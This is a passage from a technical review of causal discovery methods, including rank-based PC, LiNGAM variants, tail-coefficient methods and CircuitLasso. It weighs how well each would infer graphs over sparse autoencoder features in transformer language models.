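Ranks limit the influence of extreme values, because the largest value in a sample has the same rank whether it is 10 or 8,000. *PC Algorithm for Gaussian Copula Graphical Models* (Harris and Drton, 2012) uses ranks to extend PC to *Gaussian copula* data, which some versions of IDA also allow. In such data, each variable is a strictly increasing function of a hidden one, and the hidden variables are jointly Gaussian. These functions preserve every conditional independence, so PC needs only the correlations between the hidden variables, and it can estimate them from the ranks without knowing the functions.

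There are two standard rank correlations. Spearman's ρₛ is the ordinary correlation between the ranks. For Kendall's τₖ, we pick two tokens at random and take the probability that both variables put them in the same order, minus the probability that they put them in opposite orders. Liu, Han and colleagues (2012), in *The Nonparanormal Skeptic*, give the conversions to the hidden correlation ρ:

ρ = 2 sin(πρₛ/6) = sin(πτₖ/2)

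Using Kendall correlations without converting them first would create false edges. In the refusal example, the correlations of A with B, B with Y and A with Y are 0.8, 0.5 and 0.4, which correspond to Kendall correlations of 0.59, 0.33 and 0.26. Entering the Kendall values directly into the partial correlation formula gives a partial correlation of 0.09 between A and Y given B, instead of 0.

Harris and Drton proved that, with a suitable cut-off, the probability of recovering the wrong CPDAG is at most

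K₁ p² exp(−K₂ λ⁴ c² n / q²)

where K₁ and K₂ are constants, p is the number of variables, and q is the largest number of neighbours plus two. Among all groups of q variables, c is the smallest nonzero partial correlation and λ is the smallest eigenvalue of a correlation matrix. When the number of neighbours is bounded, the resulting consistency guarantee is as strong as Kalisch and Bühlmann's for Gaussian data. Near-copies weaken it severely. Two features with a correlation of 0.99 make λ at most 0.01, so λ⁴ is at most 10⁻⁸. This is only an upper bound on the error, and rank PC may do much better in practice.

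The simulations used 10 to 100 variables and 32 to 3,162 observations. On Gaussian data, rank PC was only marginally worse than ordinary PC. Harris and Drton then transformed each variable to a distribution so heavy-tailed that its mean is infinite. Ordinary PC now did about as badly as a method that always returns an empty graph, while rank PC kept its Gaussian performance. Rank PC also won when the noise was an 80–20 mixture of normal and Cauchy distributions, which does not fit the copula model. (Each method got its best significance level from a grid, chosen by comparison with the true graph, which isn't possible with real data.)

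These results assume continuous variables, so that no two observations have the same rank. SAE features violate this badly. If a feature fires on 1% of tokens, about 98% of token pairs are tied at zero. The Kendall correlation between the feature and an exact copy of itself is then 0.02, which the sine formula converts to 0.03. Some versions of Kendall's correlation correct for ties and would give 1 for the copy, but the sine formula doesn't hold for them.

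Yoon, Carroll and Gaynanova (2018), in *Sparse semiparametric canonical correlation analysis for data of mixed types*, adapt the copula model to excess zeros. In their version, the recorded value is U if U exceeds a threshold C, and 0 otherwise, where the U's follow a Gaussian copula. This is also how the JumpReLU activation function works in many SAEs, including the Gemma Scope ones. The method proceeds as follows:

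1. Calculate Kendall's correlation for each pair, counting ties as zero.
2. Estimate each hidden threshold as Δ = Φ⁻¹(share of zeros), which is 2.33 for a feature that fires on 1% of tokens.
3. Find the hidden correlation that would produce the observed Kendall correlation with these thresholds. There is only one, because the function relating the two is strictly increasing.
4. Adjust the resulting matrix slightly so that it is a valid correlation matrix.

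*latentcor* (2021) provides software that does this almost as fast as it calculates ordinary rank correlations. Yoon and colleagues proved that the largest error shrinks in proportion to √(log p / n), provided that the thresholds are bounded and the hidden correlations stay away from 1 and −1. Very rare features come close to violating the first condition, and near-copies come close to violating the second. The model also reduces the dependence between two features to one number, so it can't describe a pair that tends to fire together in prose but never does in code.

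### Clipped mediators and false edges

Zeros can also stop PC from removing an edge. In the refusal example, A affects Y only through B, so holding B fixed makes A and Y independent. Suppose the table contains a clipped version of B, which equals B on the 1% of tokens where B is highest and is zero everywhere else. Where the clipped version is zero, B still varies, and A still affects Y through it. On those tokens, A and Y have a correlation of 0.39, compared with 0.40 in the full data. Their partial correlation given the clipped variable is 0.38, so PC keeps a false edge between A and Y. Even if B exceeded the threshold on half of all tokens, the correlation where the clipped version is zero would be 0.21. Clipping A or Y instead of B doesn't cause this problem, because any function of A is independent of any function of Y when B is fixed.

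Biologists have the same problem with *dropouts*, measurements that read zero although the gene was active. In *Gene Regulatory Network Inference in the Presence of Dropouts*, Dai, Ng and colleagues (2024) proved that under their assumptions dropouts never hide a dependence between genes but can hide independences, so the inferred graph tends to be too dense. Their remedy is to delete, before each test, every row in which a conditioning variable is zero. A nonzero reading is accurate, so conditioning on it is as good as conditioning on the true value. The two variables being tested can keep their zeros.

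Dai and colleagues tested nine algorithms on ten simulated data sets in which half of the values had dropped out. Deleting rows beat using all the data in 64 of the 90 combinations. Filling in the zeros with estimates was worse than leaving them alone in 45 combinations, and reducing each gene to "on" or "off" was worse in 58. The last result is a reason not to record only whether a feature fires. Sun, Yao and colleagues (2025) also warn that ordinary tests on discretized data can lead to wrong conclusions. In *A Sample-Efficient Conditional Independence Test in the Presence of Discretization*, they test the underlying continuous variables instead.

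Deleting rows discards far more of the data for SAE features than for genes. If features fire independently on 1% of tokens each, a million tokens leave 10,000 rows when conditioning on one feature, 100 on two and only one on three. Related features fire together more often than that, so more rows would remain, but still too few for large conditioning sets.

It is also unclear whether a zero in an SAE is a measurement error. Later layers read the activation vector h, which may contain a small component along a feature's direction even when the SAE reports zero for that feature. If the model uses these small components, clipping them to zero is a measurement error and creates false edges. If they are only interference from other features and don't affect the model's computation, zero is the right value and there is no reason to delete the rows. Dai and colleagues' remedy also assumes that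 whether a variable reads zero depends only on its own true value. A TopK SAE breaks this assumption because it keeps only the k largest values at each token, so whether a feature reads zero also depends on the values of other features.

A researcher who has the encoder can avoid clipping by recording each feature's value before thresholding. These values are continuous and have few ties, but they are linear functions of h. The Pythia-70M SAEs compute 32,768 features from the 512 numbers in h, so any 513 of these values are linearly dependent (apart from a constant), which brings back the problem of deterministic relations.

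### Kernel, regression-based and tail-sensitive tests

Shah and Peters proved in 2020 that a conditional independence test that controls its false positive rate for all distributions cannot have useful power, as *On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice* (He, Pogodin and colleagues, 2025) explains. Every practical test therefore relies on assumptions about the data.

The kernel test KCI makes few assumptions about the form of the dependence. It compares every observation with every other using a similarity measure, and its running time grows with the cube of the sample size. Ramsey reported several seconds per test for 1,000 observations on a laptop. With cubic scaling, a test on 100,000 tokens would take over a month. Faster hardware helps, but PC needs thousands of tests. KCI can also produce too many false positives. He et al. trace these to errors in estimating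 how the conditioning variables predict the others, and found that the choices needed for good power tend to make the problem worse.

The generalized covariance measure (GCM) is much cheaper. It predicts X from Z and Y from Z with any regression method, including nonlinear ones, and multiplies the two residuals for each observation to get R. The test statistic is

T = √n · mean(R) / sd(R)

A flexible regression removes the false edge in the Z² example, and dividing by sd(R) corrects the French example. But this division is the same studentizing as before, so GCM fails in the same way when two features almost never fire together. GCM also detects only covariance, so it misses cases where X changes the spread of Y without changing its mean.

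*GFCM* (Averin, Moysiadis and Katakis, 2026) extends GCM to such cases. Besides the ordinary residuals, GFCM uses the size of each residual and whether the variable falls below its predicted 10%, 50% or 90% quantile. It multiplies each of these by the other variable's ordinary residual and combines the results into one p-value. The table shows results for conditioning sets of one, three and five variables. The false positive rates are for heavy-tailed conditioning variables and should be 0.05. The power figures are for an edge where X changes only the skewness of Y, with every test adjusted to a 5% false positive rate. RCoT is a fast approximation to a kernel test, and BLITZ is another fast test based on residuals.

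| Test | False positives, n = 2,000 | False positives, n = 100,000 | Power, n = 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCM with boosted trees | 0.27, 0.12, 0.25 | 0.93, 1.00, 1.00 | 0.08, 0.06, 0.03 |
| RCoT | 0.04, 0.11, 0.91 | 0.06, 0.97, 1.00 | 0.41, 0.11, 0.06 |
| BLITZ | 0.06, 0.06, 0.05 | 0.08, 0.06, 0.05 | 0.16, 0.12, 0.21 |
| GFCM | 0.05, 0.07, 0.06 | 0.06, 0.07, 0.06 | 0.99, 0.90, 0.86 |

The second column of numbers shows that GCM with boosted trees became much worse with more data, which is a concern for anyone planning to use a million tokens. The √n in the statistic magnifies any systematic error left by the regression. The same happened with a spline, a smooth curve made of polynomial pieces, when the number of pieces was fixed. GFCM uses more pieces as the sample grows, and first converts the conditioning variables to ranks so that extreme values don't use up most of the pieces. It also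 includes the variables' original values to capture linear effects. The poor results for GCM therefore come from the regression method more than from GCM itself.

On random graphs with eight variables and 100,000 observations, PC's skeletons averaged 0.61 errors with GFCM as the independence test and 1.22 with BLITZ, the next best test. Averin and colleagues rebuilt the nine edges of a physical system of lights and sensors so that each cause changed only the spread of its effect. GFCM recovered 89% of these edges, while the Fisher test recovered none.

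GFCM's extra power probably matters less for SAE features than these results suggest. With 100,000 observations, RCoT and BLITZ also detect the skewness edge at least 90% of the time. Sparse features are close to binary, and for two binary variables, zero covariance already implies independence. If a feature is zero on 99% of tokens, its 10%, 50% and 90% quantiles are all zero, so the three quantile checks measure little more than whether it fires. Testing how strongly it fires would require higher quantiles.

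GFCM's good error rates may not carry over to sparse features either. The stock market returns that Averin and colleagues used as real heavy-tailed data had an excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) of 4.26, whereas a feature that fires on 1% of tokens has an excess kurtosis of at least about 95. GFCM is also slow. One test with 100,000 observations and 20 conditioning variables took 22 seconds, so running one test of that size on every pair among 500 features would take about a month on the same machine.

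### Sample size and significance

With enough tokens, even a well-calibrated test rejects independence in almost every case, so PC needs a cut-off on the size of the dependence. A correlation of 0.02 over a million independent tokens gives a test statistic of about 20. In the previous section's example, where tokens come from shared documents, the statistic is only 2.1, too small to reject independence at α = 0.01, but ten times as many documents would raise it to 6.6.

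Correlation is a misleading measure of how strongly sparse features depend on each other. If two features each fire with constant strength on 1% of a million tokens, we would expect 100 joint firings by chance. A correlation of 0.02 corresponds to about 300. The problem is worse when the firing rates differ. If one feature fires on 10% of tokens and another fires on 0.1%, always together with the first, their correlation is only 0.095, again assuming constant strength. A cut-off of 0.1 would therefore remove the edge between them.

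The ratio of observed joint firings to the number expected by chance would be less biased against rare features. It is 3 and 10 in these two examples. But this ratio is very noisy when the expected number is small, and the consistency theorems for PC don't cover it. If PC uses correlation instead, a cut-off low enough to keep the rare feature's edge would also keep many weak edges between common features, while a higher one would make rare features look isolated.

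## Using non-Gaussian noise to find causal direction

Non-Gaussian activations are a problem for the Fisher test, but they also contain information about causal direction that Gaussian data lack. In the refusal example, PC could not orient the edge between chemical names (A) and danger (B). No other method could have done so from the same data, because with linear effects and Gaussian noise, A → B and B → A can produce the same joint distribution. When the effects are linear but the noise is not Gaussian, the two graphs produce different distributions, and several methods use this difference to choose between graphs in the same Markov equivalence class.

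### Residuals that are independent in one direction only

Many of these methods rest on LiNGAM, the linear non-Gaussian acyclic model, which Shimizu and colleagues introduced in 2006. Leyder, Raymaekers and Verdonck (2023), in *TSLiNGAM*, write it as

x = Bx + e

Each entry bᵢⱼ of the matrix B (unrelated to feature B) is the direct effect of variable j on variable i. The graph must have no cycles, and the noise terms in e must be continuous, non-Gaussian and independent of one another, with nonzero variances.

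Suppose that B = 0.8A + N, as before, but that A and N are not Gaussian. A has variance 1 and N has variance 0.36. Regressing B on A gives a slope of 0.8 and leaves the residual N, which is independent of A. Regressing A on B also gives a slope of 0.8, because both features have variance 1, but the residual is

A − 0.8B = 0.36A − 0.8N

This residual is uncorrelated with B, as least-squares residuals always are. But B and the residual are both linear combinations of A and N, and by the Darmois–Skitovich theorem they can be independent only if A and N are both Gaussian. So if either is non-Gaussian, only the regression in the causal direction leaves an independent residual.

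The dependence is easy to see when the tails are heavy. If B is large because A is large, the residual is about 0.45B, and if B is large because N is large, the residual is about −0.8B. The residual therefore tends to grow in magnitude with B, whereas in the causal direction N has the same spread at every value of A.

If LiNGAM's assumptions hold, the joint distribution determines the whole matrix B, so only one DAG remains. This follows from writing the model as x = Me, where M = (I − B)⁻¹. Independent component analysis, a method for separating mixed signals, recovers M up to the order and scale of its columns, and only one choice of order and scale fits a graph without cycles. In the refusal example, IDA's set of possible effects for A would shrink from {0.4, 0} to {0.4}.

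Independent component analysis can get stuck on a wrong solution. DirectLiNGAM, a later algorithm, avoids this by working with the residuals:

1. Regress every variable on each of the others in turn.
2. Find the variable that is closest to independent of all the residuals from regressions on it, and put it next in the causal order.
3. Replace each remaining variable with its residual from the regression on that variable, then start again.

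A variable is independent of all those residuals exactly when none of the other remaining variables causes it. The residuals in step 3 follow a LiNGAM model with the same causal order, so the procedure can continue.

### Making LiNGAM robust to outliers

DirectLiNGAM uses least squares, which is sensitive to the outliers that heavy tails produce. Leyder and colleagues simulated 500 observations of X₂ = X₁ + noise and replaced one with an outlier. For some positions of the outlier, DirectLiNGAM inferred that X₂ causes X₁. Their version, TSLiNGAM, uses the Theil–Sen slope, which is the median slope of the lines through all pairs of observations. TSLiNGAM got the direction right in all 100 runs for every position they tried.

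They also simulated graphs with ten variables and counted how often each method recovered a fully correct order. The table gives the results for 300 observations. EASE, described below, uses only the most extreme observations.

| Noise | TSLiNGAM | DirectLiNGAM | EASE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student-t, 1 degree of freedom | 98% | 64% | 45% |
| Student-t, 2 degrees of freedom | 71% | 64% | 8% |
| Student-t, 5 degrees of freedom | 15% | 16% | 0.1% |
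| Pareto | 100% | 84% | 3% |
| Lognormal | 99% | 92% | 1% |
| Exponential | 94% | 90% | 0.1% |

All three methods do badly in the third row, where the noise is closest to Gaussian. More data should help, and text is plentiful, but the running time of both LiNGAM methods grows with the cube of the number of variables. Going by the paper's timings, TSLiNGAM would need nearly three days for 500 features with only 300 tokens.

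The Theil–Sen slope is also a poor choice for SAE features. Suppose A fires on 1% of tokens and makes B fire on 40% of those. In nearly every pair of tokens with different values of A, A fires on only one token. B is zero on both tokens in more than half of these pairs, so the median slope is zero and the method misses the effect.

### Extreme causes and extreme effects

Gnecco, Peters and colleagues (2020), in *Causal discovery in heavy-tailed models*, use only the tails. If X₁ causes X₂ and both are heavy-tailed, an extreme X₁ makes X₂ extreme, but X₂ can also become extreme for reasons unrelated to X₁. They measure this asymmetry with the *causal tail coefficient*

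Γ₁₂ = lim E[F₂(X₂) | F₁(X₁) > u] as u → 1

where F₁ and F₂ are the cumulative distribution functions of the two variables. F₂(X₂) is thus the percentile of X₂, written as a fraction, and Γ₁₂ is its average when X₁ is at its most extreme. If the variables are independent, Γ₁₂ is ½.

The theory assumes a linear model with positive coefficients and independent noise. The probability that a noise term exceeds x must fall roughly like x^(−α), with the same α for every variable. A large sum of such terms is then almost always due to a single large term.

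Let α = 3 in the refusal example, and let N have the same distribution as A at 0.6 times the scale. An extreme A makes B extreme, so Γ from A to B is 1. When B is extreme, the cause is an extreme A in 0.8³/(0.8³ + 0.6³) = 70% of cases. In the other 30%, the cause is an extreme N, and A's percentile averages 0.5. Γ from B to A is therefore 0.70 + 0.30 × 0.5 = 0.85.

In general,

Γⱼₖ = ½ + ½ · (Σ β(h→j)^α over common ancestors h of j and k) / (Σ β(h→j)^α over all ancestors h of j)

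where β(h→j) is the total effect of h on j, every variable counts as its own ancestor, and the noise terms are on a common scale. The second term is the share of j's extreme values that come from ancestors it has in common with k, divided by two. Gnecco and colleagues use this formula to prove that the two coefficients identify the relationship:

| Γ₁₂ | Γ₂₁ | Relationship |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | between ½ and 1 | X₁ causes X₂ |
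| between ½ and 1 | 1 | X₂ causes X₁ |
| between ½ and 1 | between ½ and 1 | a common cause, and neither causes the other |
| ½ | ½ | no causal link |

"Causes" here includes effects through other variables, and a pair in the first two rows may also have a common cause. To estimate Γ₁₂, they average the percentile of X₂ over the k observations with the largest X₁, with k around n^0.4, or about 250 for a million tokens. Their algorithm, EASE (extremal ancestral search), then builds a causal order:

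1. Estimate the coefficient for every ordered pair of variables.
2. For each remaining variable, find the largest coefficient to it from any other remaining variable. If its true value is below 1, none of them causes it.
3. Put the variable for which this value is smallest next in the order, remove it, and return to step 2.

EASE is fast. For 16,384 features and a million tokens, ranking the values and calculating the coefficients would take several minutes at a billion operations per second.

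### Hidden common causes and unequal tails

Each coefficient depends on only two variables, so it stays the same whether or not the others are recorded. The theorem therefore still holds and EASE remains consistent even with hidden common causes, which can mislead both PC and standard LiNGAM. The third row of the table can also reveal an unrecorded common cause. The ability to handle hidden common causes is the method's main attraction for SAE data, where the error terms are unrecorded.

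The method depends on the hidden causes having tails comparable to those of the other noise terms. If X₁ causes X₂ but has a heavier tail than the noise in X₂, nearly all extreme values of X₂ come from X₁, so both coefficients are 1 and the direction can't be determined from them. If neither causes the other, and their hidden common cause has a heavier tail than the noise in X₁ but not than the noise in X₂, then Γ₁₂ is 1 and Γ₂₁ is lower, which looks like an effect of X₁ on X₂. This false effect doesn't make the order from EASE wrong, since either order is valid for two variables that don't affect each other.

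Gnecco and colleagues tested EASE on data where the true causal direction is known. Using 4,600 daily measurements from 12 stations on the upper Danube and its tributaries, both EASE and the original LiNGAM algorithm placed every upstream station before the stations downstream of it. They then tested whether the methods could recover the order of the days in a week of values from a single station, treated as seven unlabelled variables. EASE found the correct order for 11 of the 12 stations and LiNGAM for 9.

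In simulations with up to 50 variables and very heavy tails (α = 1.5), EASE did better than rank-based PC in all four settings, including one with hidden common causes. Rank-based PC was only slightly better than a random graph. A pairwise variant of LiNGAM did best in three of the four, so the bulk of the data may carry more information about causal direction than the tails.

### Extensions in 2026

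Routh and Bai (2026), in *Heavy Tailed Homogeneous Structural Causal Models*, drop the assumption of linearity. They let each variable be any continuous, non-negative function of its parents and noise, as long as doubling all the inputs doubles the output and setting some inputs to zero never increases it. Sums, maximums and Euclidean norms meet these conditions, and different variables may use different functions. Routh and Bai prove that the tail coefficients still distinguish the four cases in the table.

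*Rate-Based Causal Discovery for Heavy-Tailed Models* (Routh, 2026) adds a way to estimate such models, under the slightly stronger condition that raising an input never lowers the output. If i causes j, then Xⱼ is always at least Fᵢⱼ times Xᵢ, where Fᵢⱼ is the response of j to a unit shock at i. Routh estimates Fᵢⱼ by the smallest ratio Xⱼ/Xᵢ among the observations with the largest Xᵢ. If i does not cause j, the estimate shrinks towards zero as the sample size n grows, at a rate of n^(−1/α) for power-law tails. Routh therefore uses a cut-off that shrinks more slowly. In the reported settings of simulations with up to 30 variables and 50,000 observations, the method found at least 96.8% of the true ancestor relations and misclassified at most 3.1% of ordered pairs.

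The Danube was harder, and with 430 floods the method got the order right only when it used the 8 to 28 largest floods at each station. At best, it misclassified 9.8% of ordered pairs, compared with 13.6% for a graph with no relations. Routh attributes the false relations to storms that hit neighbouring catchments together.

This estimator would be extremely fragile for SAE features. If feature j is zero on even one of the tokens where feature i is largest, the smallest ratio is zero, and so is the estimated effect of i on j.

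*Causal and conditional tail coefficients* (Bücher and Krali, 2026) works out the sampling error of the estimated coefficients. In the example with A and B, the coefficient of 0.85 has a standard error of about 0.02 when k is 250, so it is easy to distinguish from 1. A true value of exactly 1 is awkward because 1 is the maximum and the estimate's limiting variance there is zero. Bücher and Krali therefore look for all pairs whose coefficient is above a cut-off such as 0.95. They calculate simultaneous confidence intervals for all pairs and draw two graphs. The lower graph contains the pairs whose whole interval lies above the cut-off, and the upper graph contains every pair whose interval reaches above it. In large samples, the true set of pairs lies between the two graphs with at least the chosen probability.

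Reaching the nominal coverage can require a very large sample. In simulations with 20 variables and an edge between 20% of pairs, graphs with a nominal coverage of 90% contained the true set 1% of the time with 500 observations, 31% with 5,000, and 83% with 50,000. A graph of several hundred features would presumably need far more observations, even if the statistical model were correct.

### Whether activations fit these models

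LiNGAM's linearity assumption fails whenever feature A fires and feature B stays at zero. The residual B − bA then equals −bA, which depends on A even if A causes B. DirectLiNGAM still returns a causal order, because it picks whichever variable looks least dependent on the residuals. Testing the residuals for independence can reveal the problem, so researchers should do this before trusting the order.

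Any joint firing rates of two on-off variables are compatible with either causal direction, so all the information about direction has to come from how strongly the features fire. If they fire with nearly constant strength, it may be impossible to infer the direction.

The noise terms are also unlikely to be independent, since the same prompt determines all of them. The tail coefficient still works if the dependence comes from hidden causes with comparable tails, but it handles zeros badly. If a feature fires on 1% of tokens, 99% of its values are zero, and the standard estimator gives every zero a percentile of 0.99. Any two such features would then have coefficients of at least 0.99 in both directions, even if they are unrelated. Breaking ties at random fixes this, but the coefficient still stays close to ½ when A suppresses B, because B is then zero, as it is on most tokens. Gnecco and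 colleagues have a version for negative effects that counts unusually low values as extreme, but SAE features have no lower tail.

Sparse features may also lack the heavy tails the theorem requires. Zeros alone give them a high kurtosis, but if their nonzero values follow the positive half of a normal distribution, the largest are no more extreme than those of a normal variable. Bücher and Krali show that two jointly Gaussian variables with any positive correlation have a coefficient of 1 in both directions. Similarly, with these sparse features, a B far enough into the tail usually requires large contributions from both A and N, so A is large too. Some asymmetry may remain at the thresholds researchers can use, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

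Normalization layers create a further difficulty. Before an attention or feed-forward layer receives the vector h, the transformer rescales it to a roughly fixed length. This limits how much any one feature can contribute to the rescaled vector, and as one feature grows, the contributions of all the others shrink. The tail coefficient uses ranks, so compressing a variable's values after the model has computed them doesn't affect it, provided their order stays the same. Limiting the effect of one variable on another is more serious. Suppose A rarely fires and can add at most 2 to B, and the noise in B is standard normal. At the most extreme values of A, the average percentile of B is only 0.92, so A no longer meets the condition for a cause. Routh and Bai's more general model doesn't help, because it requires a function's output to double when its input doubles, whereas doubling h leaves the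 rescaled vector unchanged.

Neither approach works on copies or near-copies. Regressing one exact copy on the other leaves a residual of zero in both directions, and both tail coefficients are 1. If A and B have a correlation of 0.99, again with α = 3, then on average fewer than one of the 250 largest values of B comes from B's own noise, and only such values can show that B does not cause A.

### Layer order as an answer key

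The methods may still work on activations despite these problems. EASE was fairly robust in simulations with nonlinear effects, although those effects stayed linear in the tails. Researchers can test this using a transformer's known layer order.

A researcher could select pairs of features from different layers where ablating the earlier one changes the later one, then hide the layer numbers, run LiNGAM or EASE, and count how often the inferred direction is correct. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The test should also include correlated pairs from a single activation vector, where the correct answer is that neither feature causes the other. The tail coefficient can give that answer, but DirectLiNGAM always returns a causal order.

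A high score could still be misleading. Activations in the residual stream tend to grow with depth, and firing rates may also differ between layers, so a method could do well by sorting features by one of these properties without detecting any causes. A fair test would therefore compare the method with a simple rule that sorts by variance or firing rate. Routh's results on the Danube also suggest choosing k on one set of layers and measuring accuracy on another.

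The Danube and time-order tests also check methods against known directions, but on other data. None of the studies in this section includes a language model, so their success rates are weak evidence of how well the methods would work on SAE features. A method that often gets known directions between layers wrong should not be trusted where the direction is unknown.

The architecture already settles the direction of effects inside the network, so these methods would not be very useful for finding it even if they passed the check. The tail coefficient could be more useful for separating effects from common causes. In GPT-2 small, for example, it might help decide whether the "hunger/thirst" feature in layer 11 affects the "-self" feature in layer 12 or only occurs in the same sentences. Routh's method got this distinction wrong on the Danube, so this use needs its own test. Ablations can provide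 the correct answers for that test. If two features from different layers are correlated, but ablating the earlier one leaves the later one unchanged, the method should report a common cause.

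## Feature graphs learned from activations so far

No published study appears to have run PC or IDA on a language model's features. *A13 — Causal Discovery (NOTEARS / PC)*, a page in a public suite of tests for explanations of transformers, outlines a script that would run PC on the activations of attention heads and feed-forward layers and compare the resulting CPDAG with a known circuit, but the script is still a stub. The planned command uses 40 prompts and α = 0.01. If each prompt supplies one row of data, the Fisher test would keep an edge only when the correlation exceeded about 0.40, so the script would need many more prompts to find most edges.

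In other attempts to learn graphs from activations, one group ran an algorithm related to PC on attention weights, and several others used regression to connect features.

### Testing independence with attention weights

*Causal Interpretation of Self-Attention in Pre-Trained Transformers* (Rohekar, Gurwicz and Nisimov, 2023) came closest to running PC inside a language model. Its method, ABCD (attention-based causal discovery), tests conditional independence with partial correlations and returns a PAG, which allows for hidden common causes. But the graph's variables are the tokens of a single text rather than features.

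An attention layer gives each token a value vector, and each token's output is a weighted average of these vectors. If row i of a matrix A holds the weights for token i, and V holds the values, the outputs are Z = AV. In a linear causal model of the tokens, X = (I − G)⁻¹ΛU, where G holds the direct effects, U the noise and Λ its scale. Rohekar and his colleagues match A to (I − G)⁻¹Λ and the values to the noise, which turns each attention weight into a total effect. If values at different tokens are uncorrelated and have variance 1, the covariance of the outputs is

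C = AAᵀ

One pass through the model therefore supplies every correlation the tests need.

The ABCD paper justifies the condition on the values with the central limit theorem. Under that theorem, a sum of many terms can be approximately normal, but the values at different tokens can still be correlated. ABCD uses the last attention layer, after earlier layers have mixed information between tokens, so the condition probably fails.

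To see what the edges mean, suppose token 1 attends only to itself, token 2 attends equally to itself and token 1, and token 3 attends equally to itself and token 2. The formula gives a correlation of 0.71 between tokens 1 and 2, 0.5 between tokens 2 and 3, and zero between tokens 1 and 3. Token 2 is therefore a collider, and since token 3 comes later and cannot cause it, the edge between them must be 2 ↔ 3. This is correct, because outputs 2 and 3 both contain the value of token 2, and neither output feeds into the other. An attention layer computes all its outputs from the values, so no edge between two outputs is a step in the network's computation. The graph can at best describe how the text came about, which is what ABCD is meant to recover.

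Rohekar and colleagues tested ABCD on film reviews that a BERT model had classified as positive or negative. They used the graph to look for the smallest set of words whose removal would change the classification. For 60-token reviews, the sets averaged 3.5 words, compared with 6.4 and 13.1 for two methods that use the attention weights directly. Removing words is an intervention on the text, so this is evidence that the method finds influential words, but it doesn't test the graph's individual edges.

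In *A Causal World Model Underlying Next Token Prediction*, Rohekar, Gurwicz and colleagues (2024) adapted the method to GPT models. Tokens in these models attend only to themselves and earlier tokens, so the order is known. They trained models on real games of Othello and chess, then gave them random sequences of legal moves. In one Othello sequence, the graph correctly linked each move to the earlier moves that had made it possible. The models were also more likely to produce a legal next move when the independence tests gave clear results. This is compatible with a causal model of the game, but it could also happen if clear test results and legal moves both become rarer as sequences look less like the training games.

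### Sparse regression in layer order

CircuitLasso does produce graphs over features, using regression instead of independence tests. Let X have one row for each component (a feature, neuron or attention output) and one column for each prompt. As *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* describes, CircuitLasso looks for the matrix A that minimizes

‖X − AᵀX‖² + λ‖A‖₁

The entry A[i, j] is the weight of component i in predicting component j. The first term is the squared prediction error. The second is λ times the sum of the weights' absolute values, which pushes most weights to exactly zero. The nonzero weights are the edges. CircuitLasso fixes A[i, j] at zero unless i comes before j in the model's computation, which rules out cycles and splits the problem into separate regressions that can be solved quickly. The layer order sets the direction of every edge, so the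 data determine only which edges exist.

The paper tests CircuitLasso on InterpBench, a collection of small transformers whose true circuits are known. It scores each inferred circuit by *structural Hamming distance* (SHD), the number of edges one would have to add, delete or reverse to obtain the true circuit. It compares CircuitLasso with edge attribution patching (EAP), which estimates the effects of interventions from gradients, and with EAP-ig, a more accurate variant. The first two columns of numbers cover 16 synthetic tasks and one realistic task, and the last two cover only the synthetic ones.

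| Method | Mean SHD | Mean runtime | False edges per task | Missed edges per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CircuitLasso | 3.16 | 16.3 s | 0.44 | 1.90 |
| EAP-ig | 2.98 | 49.1 s | 0.54 | 1.65 |
| EAP | 3.61 | 33.7 s | 0.85 | 2.23 |

CircuitLasso is about as accurate as EAP-ig and takes a third of the time. A nonlinear version lowers the mean structural Hamming distance to 2.84 but takes 3.7 times as long as the linear one. About 81% of linear CircuitLasso's errors are missed edges, so an absent edge is weak evidence that two components are unconnected.

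These numbers are less impressive when compared with a trivial baseline. The 16 synthetic circuits have 53 edges in total, so a method that always returned an empty graph would have a mean SHD of 3.3. CircuitLasso scores 2.4, EAP-ig 2.2 and EAP 3.1. CircuitLasso finds 43% of the true edges and EAP-ig finds 50%. The realistic task is to work out which of two people in a sentence receives something. The reported averages imply that CircuitLasso and EAP-ig each made about 16 errors on this task and EAP made about 12.

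The benchmark prompts also vary in ways designed to bring out the circuit. Patching methods compare each clean prompt with a corrupted one that differs in some relevant respect, and CircuitLasso was given both sets. The data still count as observational because nobody changed an activation, but an auditor with only a log of everyday use would not have the advantage of these designed prompts.

### What CircuitLasso found in GPT-2 small

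For SAE features, CircuitLasso fits each pair of neighbouring layers separately. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* applies it to GPT-2 small on CoLA, a set of sentences that linguists have marked as acceptable or unacceptable. Each regression has 32,768 possible predictors but only 8,551 sentences, so many different sets of weights would fit the data equally well, and the penalty determines which set is selected. If two features are near-copies, the regression may keep one and drop the other only because the first fits slightly better.

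The researchers worked out what a feature represents from the words that activate it, then checked by changing a word. In "He said that himself was hungry", the "-self" feature in layer 12 has an activation of 1.35 at "himself". Replacing "himself" with "him" reduces the activation to zero. This is good evidence about what the feature responds to, but not about its edges in the graph.

Some edges look plausible, such as one from hunger in layer 9 to eating in layer 10. But an edge from eating in layer 8 to hunger in layer 9 seems backwards if one reads the graph as describing the world. The spurious edge from "hunger/thirst" to "-self" probably comes from CoLA sentences such as one about "himself" being hungry.

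The last step of the graph is a regression from the features in layer 12 to the linguists' judgements. With the chosen penalty, it predicts the judgements with 72.8% accuracy on new sentences. With a penalty so strong that almost no weights remain, accuracy is still 69.1%. The layer 12 features therefore add little to the prediction, and they are used to predict a human label rather than the next token that GPT-2 would produce.

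The researchers ablated features in GPT-2 small itself, and the features CircuitLasso selected accounted for the classification about as well as those selected by SHIFT, an intervention-based method from Marks and colleagues. This supports CircuitLasso's choice of features. To test the edges, however, the researchers set weights to zero in the fitted regression, which shows only how much the regression depends on those weights.

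They also compared the methods on predicting people's professions from their biographies without relying on gender. They ranked features by their regression weights, identified the gender-related ones by hand, and set those to zero before passing the features to a classifier. On Gemma-2-9B, this took 107 seconds and gave 81.5% accuracy, while SHIFT took 908 seconds and gave 77.1%. The edit changes only the classifier's input, so the result is useful for prediction but isn't evidence about Gemma's own computation.

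*Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* does not claim causal identification. It describes the regression as a "surrogate" for the network and warns against reading the weights as exact causal effects. The noise terms are linearization errors, since the activations are deterministic. The paper calls the graph "conservative" because the penalty removes weak dependences, whether they come from small effects or omitted causes. But a strong omitted cause can produce a large weight that the penalty does not remove.

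### Dependence graphs over Gemma Scope features

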